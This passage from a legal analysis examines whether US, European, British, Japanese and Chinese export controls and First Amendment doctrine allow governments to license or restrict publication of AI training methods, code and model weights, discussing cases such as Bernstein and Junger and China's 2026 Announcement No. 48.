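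A licensing scheme does not need all of these safeguards if it regulates only the time, place or manner of speech and not its subject. For instance, a city can require a permit for any large gathering in a park. A licence requirement for papers on training AI agents would be hard to defend on this ground, because an official would have to read a paper to know whether the requirement applied.

### Court cases on exporting knowledge

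In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the conviction of a California company that had given a French company technical help with making missile parts, although the State Department had refused to license it. The court ordered a new trial because it read the law more narrowly than the trial judge had. It held that the licence requirement covered only technical data significantly and directly related to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the requirement applied only if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use it for weapons. The court held that, with these limits, the requirement was not an unconstitutional prior restraint.

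Edler had sold help privately to one customer, so the case does not establish that the government can require a licence for publication. The limit it places on what the government can control is more useful to researchers, because a general paper on reinforcement learning is not directly related to any particular weapon, even if an engineer could use it to build one.

#### The encryption cases

Three people challenged the controls on encryption software in the 1990s, when the government still treated printed and electronic source code differently.

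The State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a book on cryptography but not a computer disk containing the book's source code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a district court in Washington upheld that decision. It assumed that the code was speech, but reasoned that the government was regulating what the code could do and not the ideas it expressed. The appeals court sent the case back after responsibility for most encryption software moved to the Commerce Department, and never ruled on Karn's free speech claim.

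Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and a paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein won in the district court and again in 1999 before a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, by which time the EAR covered his software. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that officials had too much discretion over licences, that the process had no firm time limit, and that courts could not review a refusal.

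The *Bernstein* opinion would be the best precedent for AI researchers, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a new decision on the constitutional question. As Rozenshtein notes, other courts have still cited the opinion widely.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest in controlling it. The court did not decide whether the licence requirement was constitutional, because the encryption rules had changed, and it returned the case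 to the district court.

#### Gun files

In 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take its files for 3D-printed guns off the internet. The company sued in 2015 and asked the court to let it publish while the case continued. The district court refused, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016. The majority considered the possible harm to national security more serious than a temporary restriction on the company, partly because nobody could undo the release of the files. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech, though the dissenting judge thought they were.

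In 2018 the State Department settled the case and agreed to let the company publish. Several states sued to block the settlement, and a court in Washington State stopped it from taking effect. The dispute then moved to the new Commerce Department rule, and the Fifth Circuit never ruled on whether the original licence requirement was constitutional.

None of these cases gives a final answer on licensing the publication of technical information:

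| Case | Result | Authority today |
|---|---|---|
| *Edler* (Ninth Circuit, 1978) | Licensing is constitutional if courts read it narrowly | Binding in the Ninth Circuit, but on a predecessor of the present arms export law |
| *The Progressive* (district court, 1979) | Injunction against an article | The case became moot, and the decision binds no other court |
| *Karn* (district court, 1996) | Control on source code upheld | Binds no other court |
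| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Licence requirement for source code unconstitutional | Withdrawn |
| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Source code is protected speech | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Defense Distributed* (Fifth Circuit, 2016) | No temporary order allowing publication | No ruling on the free speech claim |

### A paper and its source code

Suppose BIS amended the EAR to require a licence before anyone could post a new method for training agents. A researcher who had a paper, the code and the trained weights could have a different legal claim for each.

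The paper has the best claim to First Amendment protection, because it explains an idea to other people and a computer cannot run it. A rule that applied to papers because of their subject would face strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Because the rule would also be a prior restraint, the government would probably have to show the kind of immediate harm that it failed to show in the Pentagon Papers case. The harm from a training paper is usually less direct, because a reader would need chips, data and skilled engineers to train an agent, and would then have to misuse it.

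Mark and Scher suggest that research done in a company might receive less protection than academic work. This is doubtful for a scientific paper. Courts give weaker protection to commercial speech, but that category mainly covers advertising and other proposals to make a sale, and a paper on reward design is not an advertisement merely because its author works for an AI company.

Source code can both explain a method and carry it out. Under *Junger*, a court would probably accept that training code is speech and then apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that it has an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and that it restricts speech no more than necessary. It has often won such cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that source code for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an injunction against posting it. Mark and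 Scher also cite a 2008 case in which a court rejected an engineer's "code is speech" defence to charges of exporting nuclear reactor simulation software.

A narrow licence requirement would be easier to defend than a broad one. BIS could defend a requirement for reward programs that teach an agent to evade antivirus software, because the code has a specific dangerous function. It would have more difficulty with a general reinforcement learning library, which people also use to train agents to book flights or fill in forms. Even for the dangerous code, BIS might have to let researchers describe the method in print, as it did with encryption.

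The government has tried to make this distinction easier to defend. A note in the U.S. Code records that in 1996 the President ordered officials not to treat encryption software as "technology", on the ground that the controls were aimed at what the software could do. BIS could write a similar rule for training code. But a label in a regulation does not determine whether something is speech, and the *Bernstein* panel was not persuaded that code loses its protection because it also performs a function.

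### Are model weights speech?

No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. The question became prominent in 2024, when the government asked for comments on open-weight models. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) replied that the government might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment. A group led by CDT and the software organisation Mozilla warned in a comment that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional.

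Rozenshtein disagrees, arguing that people do not generally use weights to express ideas to each other. Weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine, and even an expert cannot understand a model by reading billions of numbers. In his view, weights therefore resemble object code more than source code, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on object code. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion, but they overstate the precedent by saying the panel denied protection to object code.

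In Rozenshtein's view, the First Amendment does not protect weights as speech merely because someone could learn from them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which an inventor explains a new padlock by giving someone the lock to take apart. People can learn about the lock by examining it, but the same is true of every object, and the First Amendment does not protect every object as speech.

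Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A developer might release weights to protest AI regulation, which would express a message. Restrictions on weights might also violate the rights of people who use the model to speak, just as the government cannot ban a video game by calling it object code. He considers this argument weak for most users, because they can use a model online without having its weights.

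Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. He argues that a language model's weights are data that represent a large body of human speech. Developers choose which texts to include and how to weight them, much as an editor compiles an anthology. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the compilation of other people's speech as expressive, even when algorithms do some of the compiling.

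Paradis thinks the First Amendment can protect weights even though people cannot read them. It protects digital photographs, which are also unreadable until a program decodes them. Weights can also carry a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's.

Scholars therefore disagree about code as well as weights:

| | Training code | Language model weights |
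|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | Speech when its expressive role outweighs its function | Generally not speech |
| Mark and Scher | Probably protected | Probably not protected |
| Paradis | Mostly instructions, with intermediate scrutiny | Pure speech, with strict scrutiny |

Paradis's comparison with an editor is most convincing for a model that a developer trained to imitate carefully selected texts. It is less convincing for an agent's ability to operate a computer, which the developer may have produced by rewarding attempts because they succeeded, not because of the ideas they expressed. But such an agent usually starts as a language model, so its weights contain the results of both kinds of training, and a court could not easily protect one without the other.

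The comparison with photographs also has a weakness, because decoding a photograph gives the viewer the picture the photographer meant to share, while running a model produces answers its developer may never have imagined. Rozenshtein's view fits better with how courts have treated functional code, and is probably the safer prediction of how they would treat an agent's weights. But a judge might be reluctant to hold that the government can freely restrict a system whose main product is language.

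Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Mark and Scher give similar advice. If Congress followed this advice, the regime could include published criteria, a short deadline for decisions, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal in court.

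This approach would make a licensing law more likely to survive if a court decided that weights are speech. It would also inconvenience the government, which might have to reveal sensitive evidence or meet a deadline before it finished testing a model. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had none of these protections, but it did not forbid the company to publish its methods.

### Classifying AI research

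Mark and Scher also consider a more drastic policy, letting government agencies classify AI research even when the researchers do not work for the government. Publishing that research would then have the same consequences as publishing other classified information. The policy would need a new statute, because the ordinary classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

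Mark and Scher conclude that such a law would lead to prior restraints, which would face the test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Classifying a paper would not be enough to stop a newspaper or website from publishing it. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government had classified the documents but still had to ask a court to stop publication. Mark and Scher recommend that any law include a justification for the restraint, such as evidence of the danger.

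Mark and Scher's conclusion carries some weight because they favour restrictions on dangerous AI and would have preferred smaller legal obstacles. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the page for a revised version, describes the project as a starting point outside the supervising team's expertise. One of their arguments may also become outdated. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destruction comparable to a nuclear bomb's, but a court would consider the evidence available when it heard the case.

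The best precedent for the government may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even on peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. Mark and Scher emphasise that the government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. But the ban applied only to help coordinated with the groups, and people remained free to speak independently. The case is therefore much stronger support for controlling private help with training an agent than for controlling a public paper.

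### Born secret information

Mark and Scher take the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying AI research. The act's Restricted Data category covers information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of such material to produce energy. This information is Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it, so people call it "born secret". A physicist who works out part of a bomb design alone at home can therefore produce Restricted Data without seeing a government document.

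The doctrine would not apply to a general method for training agents. It could apply to parts of a recipe for training an agent to design nuclear weapons, such as logs in which the agent works out a design or a simulator that contains weapon data. Congress would have to pass a law to extend the doctrine to AI research in general.

Unlike the EAR, the act does not automatically lift its restrictions once information is published. If a newspaper prints Restricted Data, the information legally remains Restricted Data until the government declassifies it. The government can ask a court to stop further publication, and can prosecute people who disclose the information with intent to harm the United States or with reason to believe the disclosure will do so.

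In practice, these powers are difficult to use against information that is already public. A lawsuit can confirm that a published design is accurate, and a trial may require the government to disclose more secrets. Mark and Scher report that prosecutions over leaks of Restricted Data are very rare, and that prosecutors often rely on the Espionage Act instead. *The Progressive* is the only case they found in which a court directly considered the First Amendment limits on born secret information.

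The history of nuclear research also shows why the timing of secrecy matters. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that could have helped Germany build a bomb. One showed that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for use in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of their own faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, but could not get enough of it. However, scientists had already published much of the basic science of fission, and Germany could read it. An AI secrecy law would face the same problem with the many training methods already public.

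### Invention secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. The patent office shows defence agencies applications that might affect national security. If an agency decides that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Inventors may claim compensation for the damage an order causes, but if they break it they can lose that right and the patent, and face up to two years in prison.

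The Invention Secrecy Act covers private inventions, even if the inventor has never taken government money. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order after he applied for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months after public criticism.

An AI company that applies for a patent on an unpublished training method could receive such an order. The government cannot use the act as a general licensing system for research, because a company can keep its method as a trade secret or publish it without seeking a patent. The act also restricts foreign patent applications for inventions made in the United States, which makes it harder for an inventor to avoid an order by filing abroad.

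The government could do little with the act once a method is public. American law generally lets an inventor apply for a patent up to a year after publishing an invention, so a company that posts a training method in March could apply in June. An agency could still request a secrecy order, and the company would then need permission to discuss the invention. The criminal penalty also covers other people who knowingly break an order, but a researcher in Seoul who downloaded the paper in April would ordinarily not know about the order and would already have a copy.

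## Do other countries' export rules reach published methods?

Chinese laboratories publish many of the most detailed recipes for training agents, so an American licence requirement for publication would leave much of the supply untouched unless other governments adopted similar rules. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, suggest that worldwide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on whose technology. Developers often release a technical report along with the weights, and some of these reports explain the training in detail:

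- **July 2025.** In its report on Kimi K2, the Beijing company Moonshot AI described how it generated practice tasks for agents from more than 3,000 real software tools and over 20,000 synthetic ones. It simulated the users and the tools, and scored the agents' attempts against written criteria.
- **December 2025.** DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model described a process that produced over 1,800 training environments and 85,000 task prompts. It also listed several changes that kept reinforcement learning stable on a large scale.
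- **February 2026.** Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University explained in their report on GLM-5 how they let an agent continue attempting long tasks on some machines while others updated the model. This avoids leaving expensive chips idle until the slowest attempt finishes.

None of these developers appears to have released its full set of environments, so anyone repeating the work would have to build many of them. The reports still give other laboratories a good account of what worked.

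The United States has little basis for controlling such a report. A paper written in Beijing is neither in the United States nor of American origin, and it counts as published once it is on an open website. Using American chips for training does not change this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on an AI conference in Shanghai, reports that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on American-designed Blackwell-class hardware, through partners outside China. The United States can restrict the supply of that hardware. However, its only rule that treated a trained model as a product of American chips excluded published weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since rescinded that rule.

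### The General Technology Note

Outside the United States, the most widely shared exclusion for public information comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. The members agree on lists of controlled items, and each puts them into its own law. The General Technology Note to the dual-use list exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research", and the minimum information necessary for a patent application.

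Technology is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restrictions on its further dissemination, and copyright does not count as such a restriction. The American test for "published" information is almost the same. A separate note applies the exclusion to software.

The European Union includes the General Technology Note in the control list of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, which binds all member states directly. Britain kept the note in its own list after leaving the EU. A company in Paris or London can therefore send the Kimi K2 report anywhere without an export licence for the information in it. It would rarely need one even for an unpublished method, because the European lists, like the American one, have no general entry for training AI models. The exclusions matter most for specialised training methods, such as one for agents that write intrusion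 software.

#### Applied research

The European exclusion for research is narrower than the American one in one respect. The Wassenaar definition covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), research with a practical aim can still qualify as fundamental research.

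Suppose university teams in Munich and Seattle are both training agents to find software flaws and hide from antivirus programs. Both teams are free to publish but have not finished their papers. The Seattle team can share its results with a colleague in Brazil under the fundamental research exclusion. The Munich team's work probably does not count as basic scientific research because it has an obvious practical aim, so the team may need a licence to send any listed technology to the same colleague.

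The European exclusion is broader in another respect, because its definition does not mention publication. A study of why neural networks learn could qualify even if the laboratory intended to keep the results secret. Under the EAR, that intention would rule out the fundamental research exclusion.

#### Does publishing need permission?

The Wassenaar wording exempts technology that someone has already made available, but does not expressly exempt the act of making it available. The EU counts making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so uploading a controlled method to an open website could require a licence, even though sharing it afterwards would not. The EAR require no licence for the upload.

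The best-known European dispute on this point concerned bird flu. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send his paper to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier applied under protest, received the licence and published the paper. In 2013 a Dutch district court upheld the licence requirement and read the exclusions for basic research and public information narrowly. An appeals court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling how far the exclusions extend.

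The case is therefore a weak precedent, but it shows that a European government has required an export licence for a scientific paper before publication. An AI laboratory would face the same risk only if its paper contained listed technology. A paper that explained new techniques for writing intrusion software might contain it, but one on training an agent to fill in spreadsheets would not. Unlike the EAR, the General Technology Note has no detailed provision for sending drafts to reviewers and co-authors.

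British law offers more protection. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not make an export control order that restricts ordinary scientific communication, making information public, or passing on public information, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. Ministers judge the necessity themselves when they make the order, so they can still control publication if they consider it necessary. But the protection is in an Act of Parliament, whereas the American exclusions are in regulations that BIS can amend.

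Japan, also a Wassenaar member, explicitly exempts both technology that is already public and transfers intended to make technology public, except where the real purpose is to supply a particular person. So Wassenaar members can share the same basic exclusion and still disagree about whether the first publication needs a licence.

| | EAR | General Technology Note |
|---|---|---|
| Already published method | Excluded | Excluded |
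| First publication | Needs no licence | Unsettled in the EU. Exempt in Japan |
| Unpublished applied research that the team is free to publish | Excluded if researchers ordinarily publish such results | Usually not excluded |
| Unpublished basic research that the team will keep secret | Not excluded | Can be excluded |
| Published encryption source code | Notice required for non-standard cryptography | Excluded |

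### China's Announcement No. 48

China is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement and has its own lists. One of them is the *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. According to the introduction to the English translation by CSET, an American research centre, nobody may export the technologies in the first part under any circumstances, while the second, much longer part lists technologies whose export is restricted. China also has two dual-use control lists.

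On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD. FDD compared the idea to the American order against Anthropic the month before. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society's researchers that the government had not pressed them to close their models.

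In Announcement No. 48 on 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

#### Which models and methods?

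The large-model entries use three main tests, which EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes as alternatives:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model, the same number as in the rescinded American rule.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- The model is in the global top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

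The first two tests would miss some of China's best-known open models. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of the computation is therefore:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 3 per cent of the threshold. The same estimate for GLM-5, with 40 billion parameters in use and 28.5 trillion tokens, is about 7 × 10²⁴. These figures leave out the agents' attempts during reinforcement learning, which would have to raise the total more than tenfold to reach 10²⁶.

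The ranking test matters most for efficient models of this kind, and it is also the least predictable. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that the draft does not identify which rankings count. A developer may not know its model's rank until after release, when it is too late to ask for a licence. A competitor's actions could also move a model into or out of the top ten.

The draft covers know-how as well as finished models. Under China's regulations on importing and exporting technology, transferring a patent, technical secret or technical service from China to another country can be an export. An unpublished reward function or an engineer's help with a training run could therefore qualify if it belongs to a listed technology. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes one of the listed subjects as "core LLM technologies", meaning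 the technologies behind large language models, and EconoTimes refers to large-model development. The draft therefore probably covers the recipe for a covered model. It is less clear how the three tests would apply to a general method that a laboratory had tried only on a small model, since the tests measure models.

One of the entries specific to agents prohibits exports of high-performance agents designed specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to a summary by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A separate entry prohibits exports of large models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category of data. An agent that fills in expense claims would not fall under the first entry but could still fall under another.

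The draft is strictest about hacking. It would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find vulnerabilities. A Chinese company with an unpublished method for training agents to write intrusion software might therefore be unable to export it at all, while an American company could apply for a licence to export the same method.

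*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry researcher who describes the approach as tiered, with exports of "core" large models prohibited and exports of "important" ones restricted. The ministry says most AI technologies will remain freely exportable.

#### Access and deployment abroad

The Chinese draft is clearer about online access to a model than the American order against Anthropic was. In a statement reprinted in full by the financial news site 金融界 as *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Customers abroad can use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without this counting as a technology export. Installing the model on servers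 abroad does count, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

Training abroad is harder to classify. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers overseas, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. A laboratory that rents a data centre in Malaysia has to send its training code there, and that code may be unpublished. If sending it counts as an export of restricted technology, the draft rules could affect unpublished training methods long before anyone sells or releases a model.

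#### The registration duty

The new catalogue entries are only a proposal, but a related duty took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology in the draft. The announcement names four situations:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
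- a change that makes a foreign entity the technology's owner or actual controller;
- any other situation that the ministry specifies.

The duty also applies to exports that had started but not finished by that date. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is in the draft. They must report its sender, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

Registration differs from a licence, and the announcement does not describe a process for refusing registration. The spokesperson said the duty to register would help the ministry learn about demand for exports and guard against risks. Registration lets the ministry find out what companies plan to export before it finishes the rules, and it could contact a company whose plans worry it.

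Open releases do not fit this system well. A licence that lets anyone use a model arguably authorises use abroad, which is on the list, but a public download has no single recipient, particular destination or price. Even so, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

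#### What the exclusion covers

Announcement No. 48 excludes AI technologies that have "already" entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. If the ministries adopt this wording, the new controls will not cover the methods in the Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 reports or the weights their developers have released. Anyone who has downloaded the files can keep using them and share them without a Chinese export licence.

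The exclusion resembles the American one but is much less detailed. It does not define the public domain or specify whether a model qualifies if its licence limits commercial use. It also does not require the rights holder to have made the technology public, so leaked training methods raise the same question as under the American rule. As under the EAR, publishing an algorithm would presumably not exempt any settings the laboratory withheld.

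The exclusion appears only in the announcement's description of the AI entries. For biomedicine and solar power, the ministries instead offer easier licensing or limit the scope of certain entries. They seem to have written the exclusion to protect open AI development, not to establish a general principle that public knowledge is beyond export control.

### Does the first open release need a licence?

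The exclusion covers only technology that is "already" public, which leaves unclear whether it covers the act of publishing. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model that meets one of the three tests and plans to post the weights and training code on an open website. The exclusion would apply after the upload but not before it. The draft's effect on open AI depends largely on how the ministries treat the upload itself.

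One interpretation is that the laboratory needs no permission, because the upload makes the technology public and the announcement excludes technology that is public through open-source release. BIS interprets the EAR the same way. China's regulations on technology exports also refer to transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free public upload does not obviously fit any of these.

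The ministry's own explanation suggests otherwise. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the technology exports that would qualify for automatic licensing and similar measures, and separately said that technology already in the public domain would be outside the controls. Technology outside the controls would not need an automatic licence, so the ministry appears to consider the first open release an export. The business news outlet Caixin (财新网) interpreted the draft the same way, reporting in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that the controls would not cover models already released openly and that future open releases could receive automatic licences. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also includes open-source releases among the exports eligible for automatic licensing.

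The second interpretation has better support because it explains why the ministry mentioned both measures. The reported registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are also consistent with it, but they are weaker evidence because a cautious company might register without a clear duty.

An automatic licence would be a light burden if it worked as the ministry promises. The spokesperson said exporters could basically proceed as soon as they had filed. Under the ordinary procedure for restricted technology, the authorities have 30 working days to review an application, and up to 15 more to issue the licence once the exporter has a contract. However, even with an automatic licence, the government learns of a release beforehand, and it can easily tighten control later by removing open releases from the list of exports that qualify.

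Technology in the catalogue's prohibited part is a harder case, because a licence cannot normally authorise its export, and the spokesperson did not say that automatic licensing would change this. A laboratory probably could not lawfully release a covered tool for generating malicious code. If it released the tool anyway, the literal wording of the exclusion would put the technology outside the controls, which the ministries almost certainly did not intend. They could fix this by limiting the exclusion to lawful releases.

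The status of new academic papers is even less certain. The spokesperson named papers as a way for technology to enter the public domain but mentioned only open-sourcing in the list of exports that qualify for automatic licensing. If a researcher in Shanghai posts a paper, without code, on training a covered agent, the posting could be an ordinary restricted export, an export that qualifies for automatic licensing, or no export at all. Treating it as an ordinary restricted export would make an explanation of a method harder to publish than the code that implements it. The ministries probably do not intend this, since the spokesperson's list of qualifying exports ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on".

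The exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish early. The new controls will not cover anything they make public before the revised catalogue takes effect, so a laboratory with a nearly finished report might prefer to release it now and deal only with registration.

The public could comment until 15 November. As of early December 2026, the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue, a summary of the comments or an answer on first releases. The registration duty therefore remains in force, and the exclusion for public technology is still a proposal.

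## What can export controls reach once a method is public?

Publishing a training method usually takes the information outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but using the method may still require expert help and a lot of computing power. The United States controls some of that help and many of the most useful chips, whether or not the method is public.

### Help from United States persons

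Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts people's activities even when they export nothing that the EAR cover. The August 2026 eCFR text, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, requires a United States person to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to "support" work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, with different country limits for each. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the requirement, which originally concerned such weapons, to military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

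For this purpose, "United States person" includes anyone in the country. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California is therefore a United States person when she advises someone else, even though she is a foreign person when a colleague shows her unpublished code.

Support includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the listed uses or users. A person can provide support without revealing any controlled technology. If a Chinese military-intelligence unit hired an American consultant to help it apply the training methods in Moonshot's Kimi K2 report, he would need a licence even though everything he explained was on a public website. BIS would review his application with a presumption of denial.

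The wording of the section supports this reading. BIS wrote an express exclusion for published information and fundamental research into the section's separate restrictions on helping Chinese chip factories, but not into the general ban. BIS's advice is consistent with this, since it tells people who export publicly available technology to check the ban as well.

The main limit is that the adviser must know about the listed use or user. An American who advises a university group in Shanghai on a published method, with no sign of a link to weapons or military intelligence, does not need a licence under this section. BIS can notify a person individually that an activity needs a licence, and can do so orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. But the ban applies to someone who already knows, even without notice.

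The ban also does not cover every military customer. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed extending it to defined military end users, military production and intelligence agencies, after Congress had given BIS broader authority over such help. The August 2026 text of section 744.6 does not include these additions, so it does not cover helping an ordinary Chinese army supply unit train an agent to process invoices, though sanctions or the State Department's rules might still apply.

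### Can publishing count as support?

Posting a method publicly probably does not count as "support", but the definition is broad enough to leave some doubt. A researcher who posts a paper as part of her job is performing employment, and she may know that foreign intelligence services read papers like hers. If that were enough, almost any useful paper could need a licence. That reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that the EAR do not restrict people's ability to publish information. A court would also have to consider the First Amendment, which protects independent speech more strongly than help coordinated with a particular group.

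The other parts of the definition cover moving items that are not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another or within a foreign country, and facilitating such movements. An ordinary upload from the United States does not fit them, but a more targeted act could. An American in Vienna who sends a public paper to a missile laboratory in Iran may be shipping an "item" between foreign countries for a listed use, although it is unclear whether BIS would apply the clause to a document that anyone can download.

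Publication would not excuse help that someone provides under a contract. If a military-intelligence unit pays an American to write a training guide, the paid work can still count as support even if the American then posts the guide publicly.

### Defence services

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are more explicit. They define a defence service to include helping a foreign person design, develop, produce, test, operate or use a defence article, such as a missile. Section 124.1 requires State Department approval for such assistance even if the American relies only on information in the public domain. In 2011 the department proposed limiting the definition to assistance that uses information outside the public domain, but it did not adopt that limit.

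The ITAR requirement applies to help for allies as well as rivals. An American engineer would need approval to show a French missile company how to apply textbook reinforcement learning to its guidance system, even though the company could buy the textbook without approval. The ban in section 744.6 on helping with chemical or biological weapons is also worldwide, but the section's ban on helping with missiles covers only certain countries.

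To count as a defence service, help must concern a defence article or the training of foreign forces. A general online tutorial on reinforcement learning concerns neither, so it is very unlikely to be one, even if a missile engineer watches it. But the part of the definition on training foreign forces mentions publications and media, so an American who writes a manual to teach a foreign air force to use an armed drone could be providing a defence service.

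Section 744.6 does not apply to an activity that another agency prohibits or requires a licence for, so the engineer would not also have to apply to BIS. The table shows how the two sets of rules apply to an American who uses only published methods.

| Activity | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Posting a general tutorial | No licence |
| Helping a Brazilian bank train an office agent | No licence |
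| Helping a Chinese university group with no known weapons or military-intelligence link | No licence under section 744.6 |
| Helping a Chinese military-intelligence unit train any agent | BIS licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Helping a French company train an agent to guide a missile | State Department approval |

### The May 2025 guidance on training

On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS also explained how its existing controls on end uses could apply to training AI models. According to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the guidance names three activities that may need a licence:

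- exporting or transferring advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a United States arms embargo;
- changing the use or user of chips already in a foreign country so that they train models for such companies;
- helping to train models for such companies, if the helper is a United States person.

These requirements depend on what the person knows as well as on a company's location. The person must know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military-intelligence use or user. A data centre in Jakarta that trains a shopping assistant for a company in Shenzhen would not meet this condition, but it might if the customer's contract described a system for analysing intercepted messages for the Chinese army.

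A provider often sees little more than the customer's name, the number of chips and the bill. BIS therefore published a list of warning signs for chip sales on the same day, including customers who are evasive about their parent company and recipients with no apparent need for so many chips. These signs may reveal who is behind an order, but they are much less useful for finding out what a model will do. This is particularly true when the customer is training a general-purpose agent, which can search captured military documents as well as a company's files.

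The May 2025 guidance probably still applies, because it interprets restrictions on end uses and on United States persons that remain in part 744 of the EAR despite the rescission of the diffusion rule. However, BIS now has a control on large amounts of rented computing power that applies regardless of the model's purpose. The guidance still matters for smaller amounts and for people who offer advice instead of chips.

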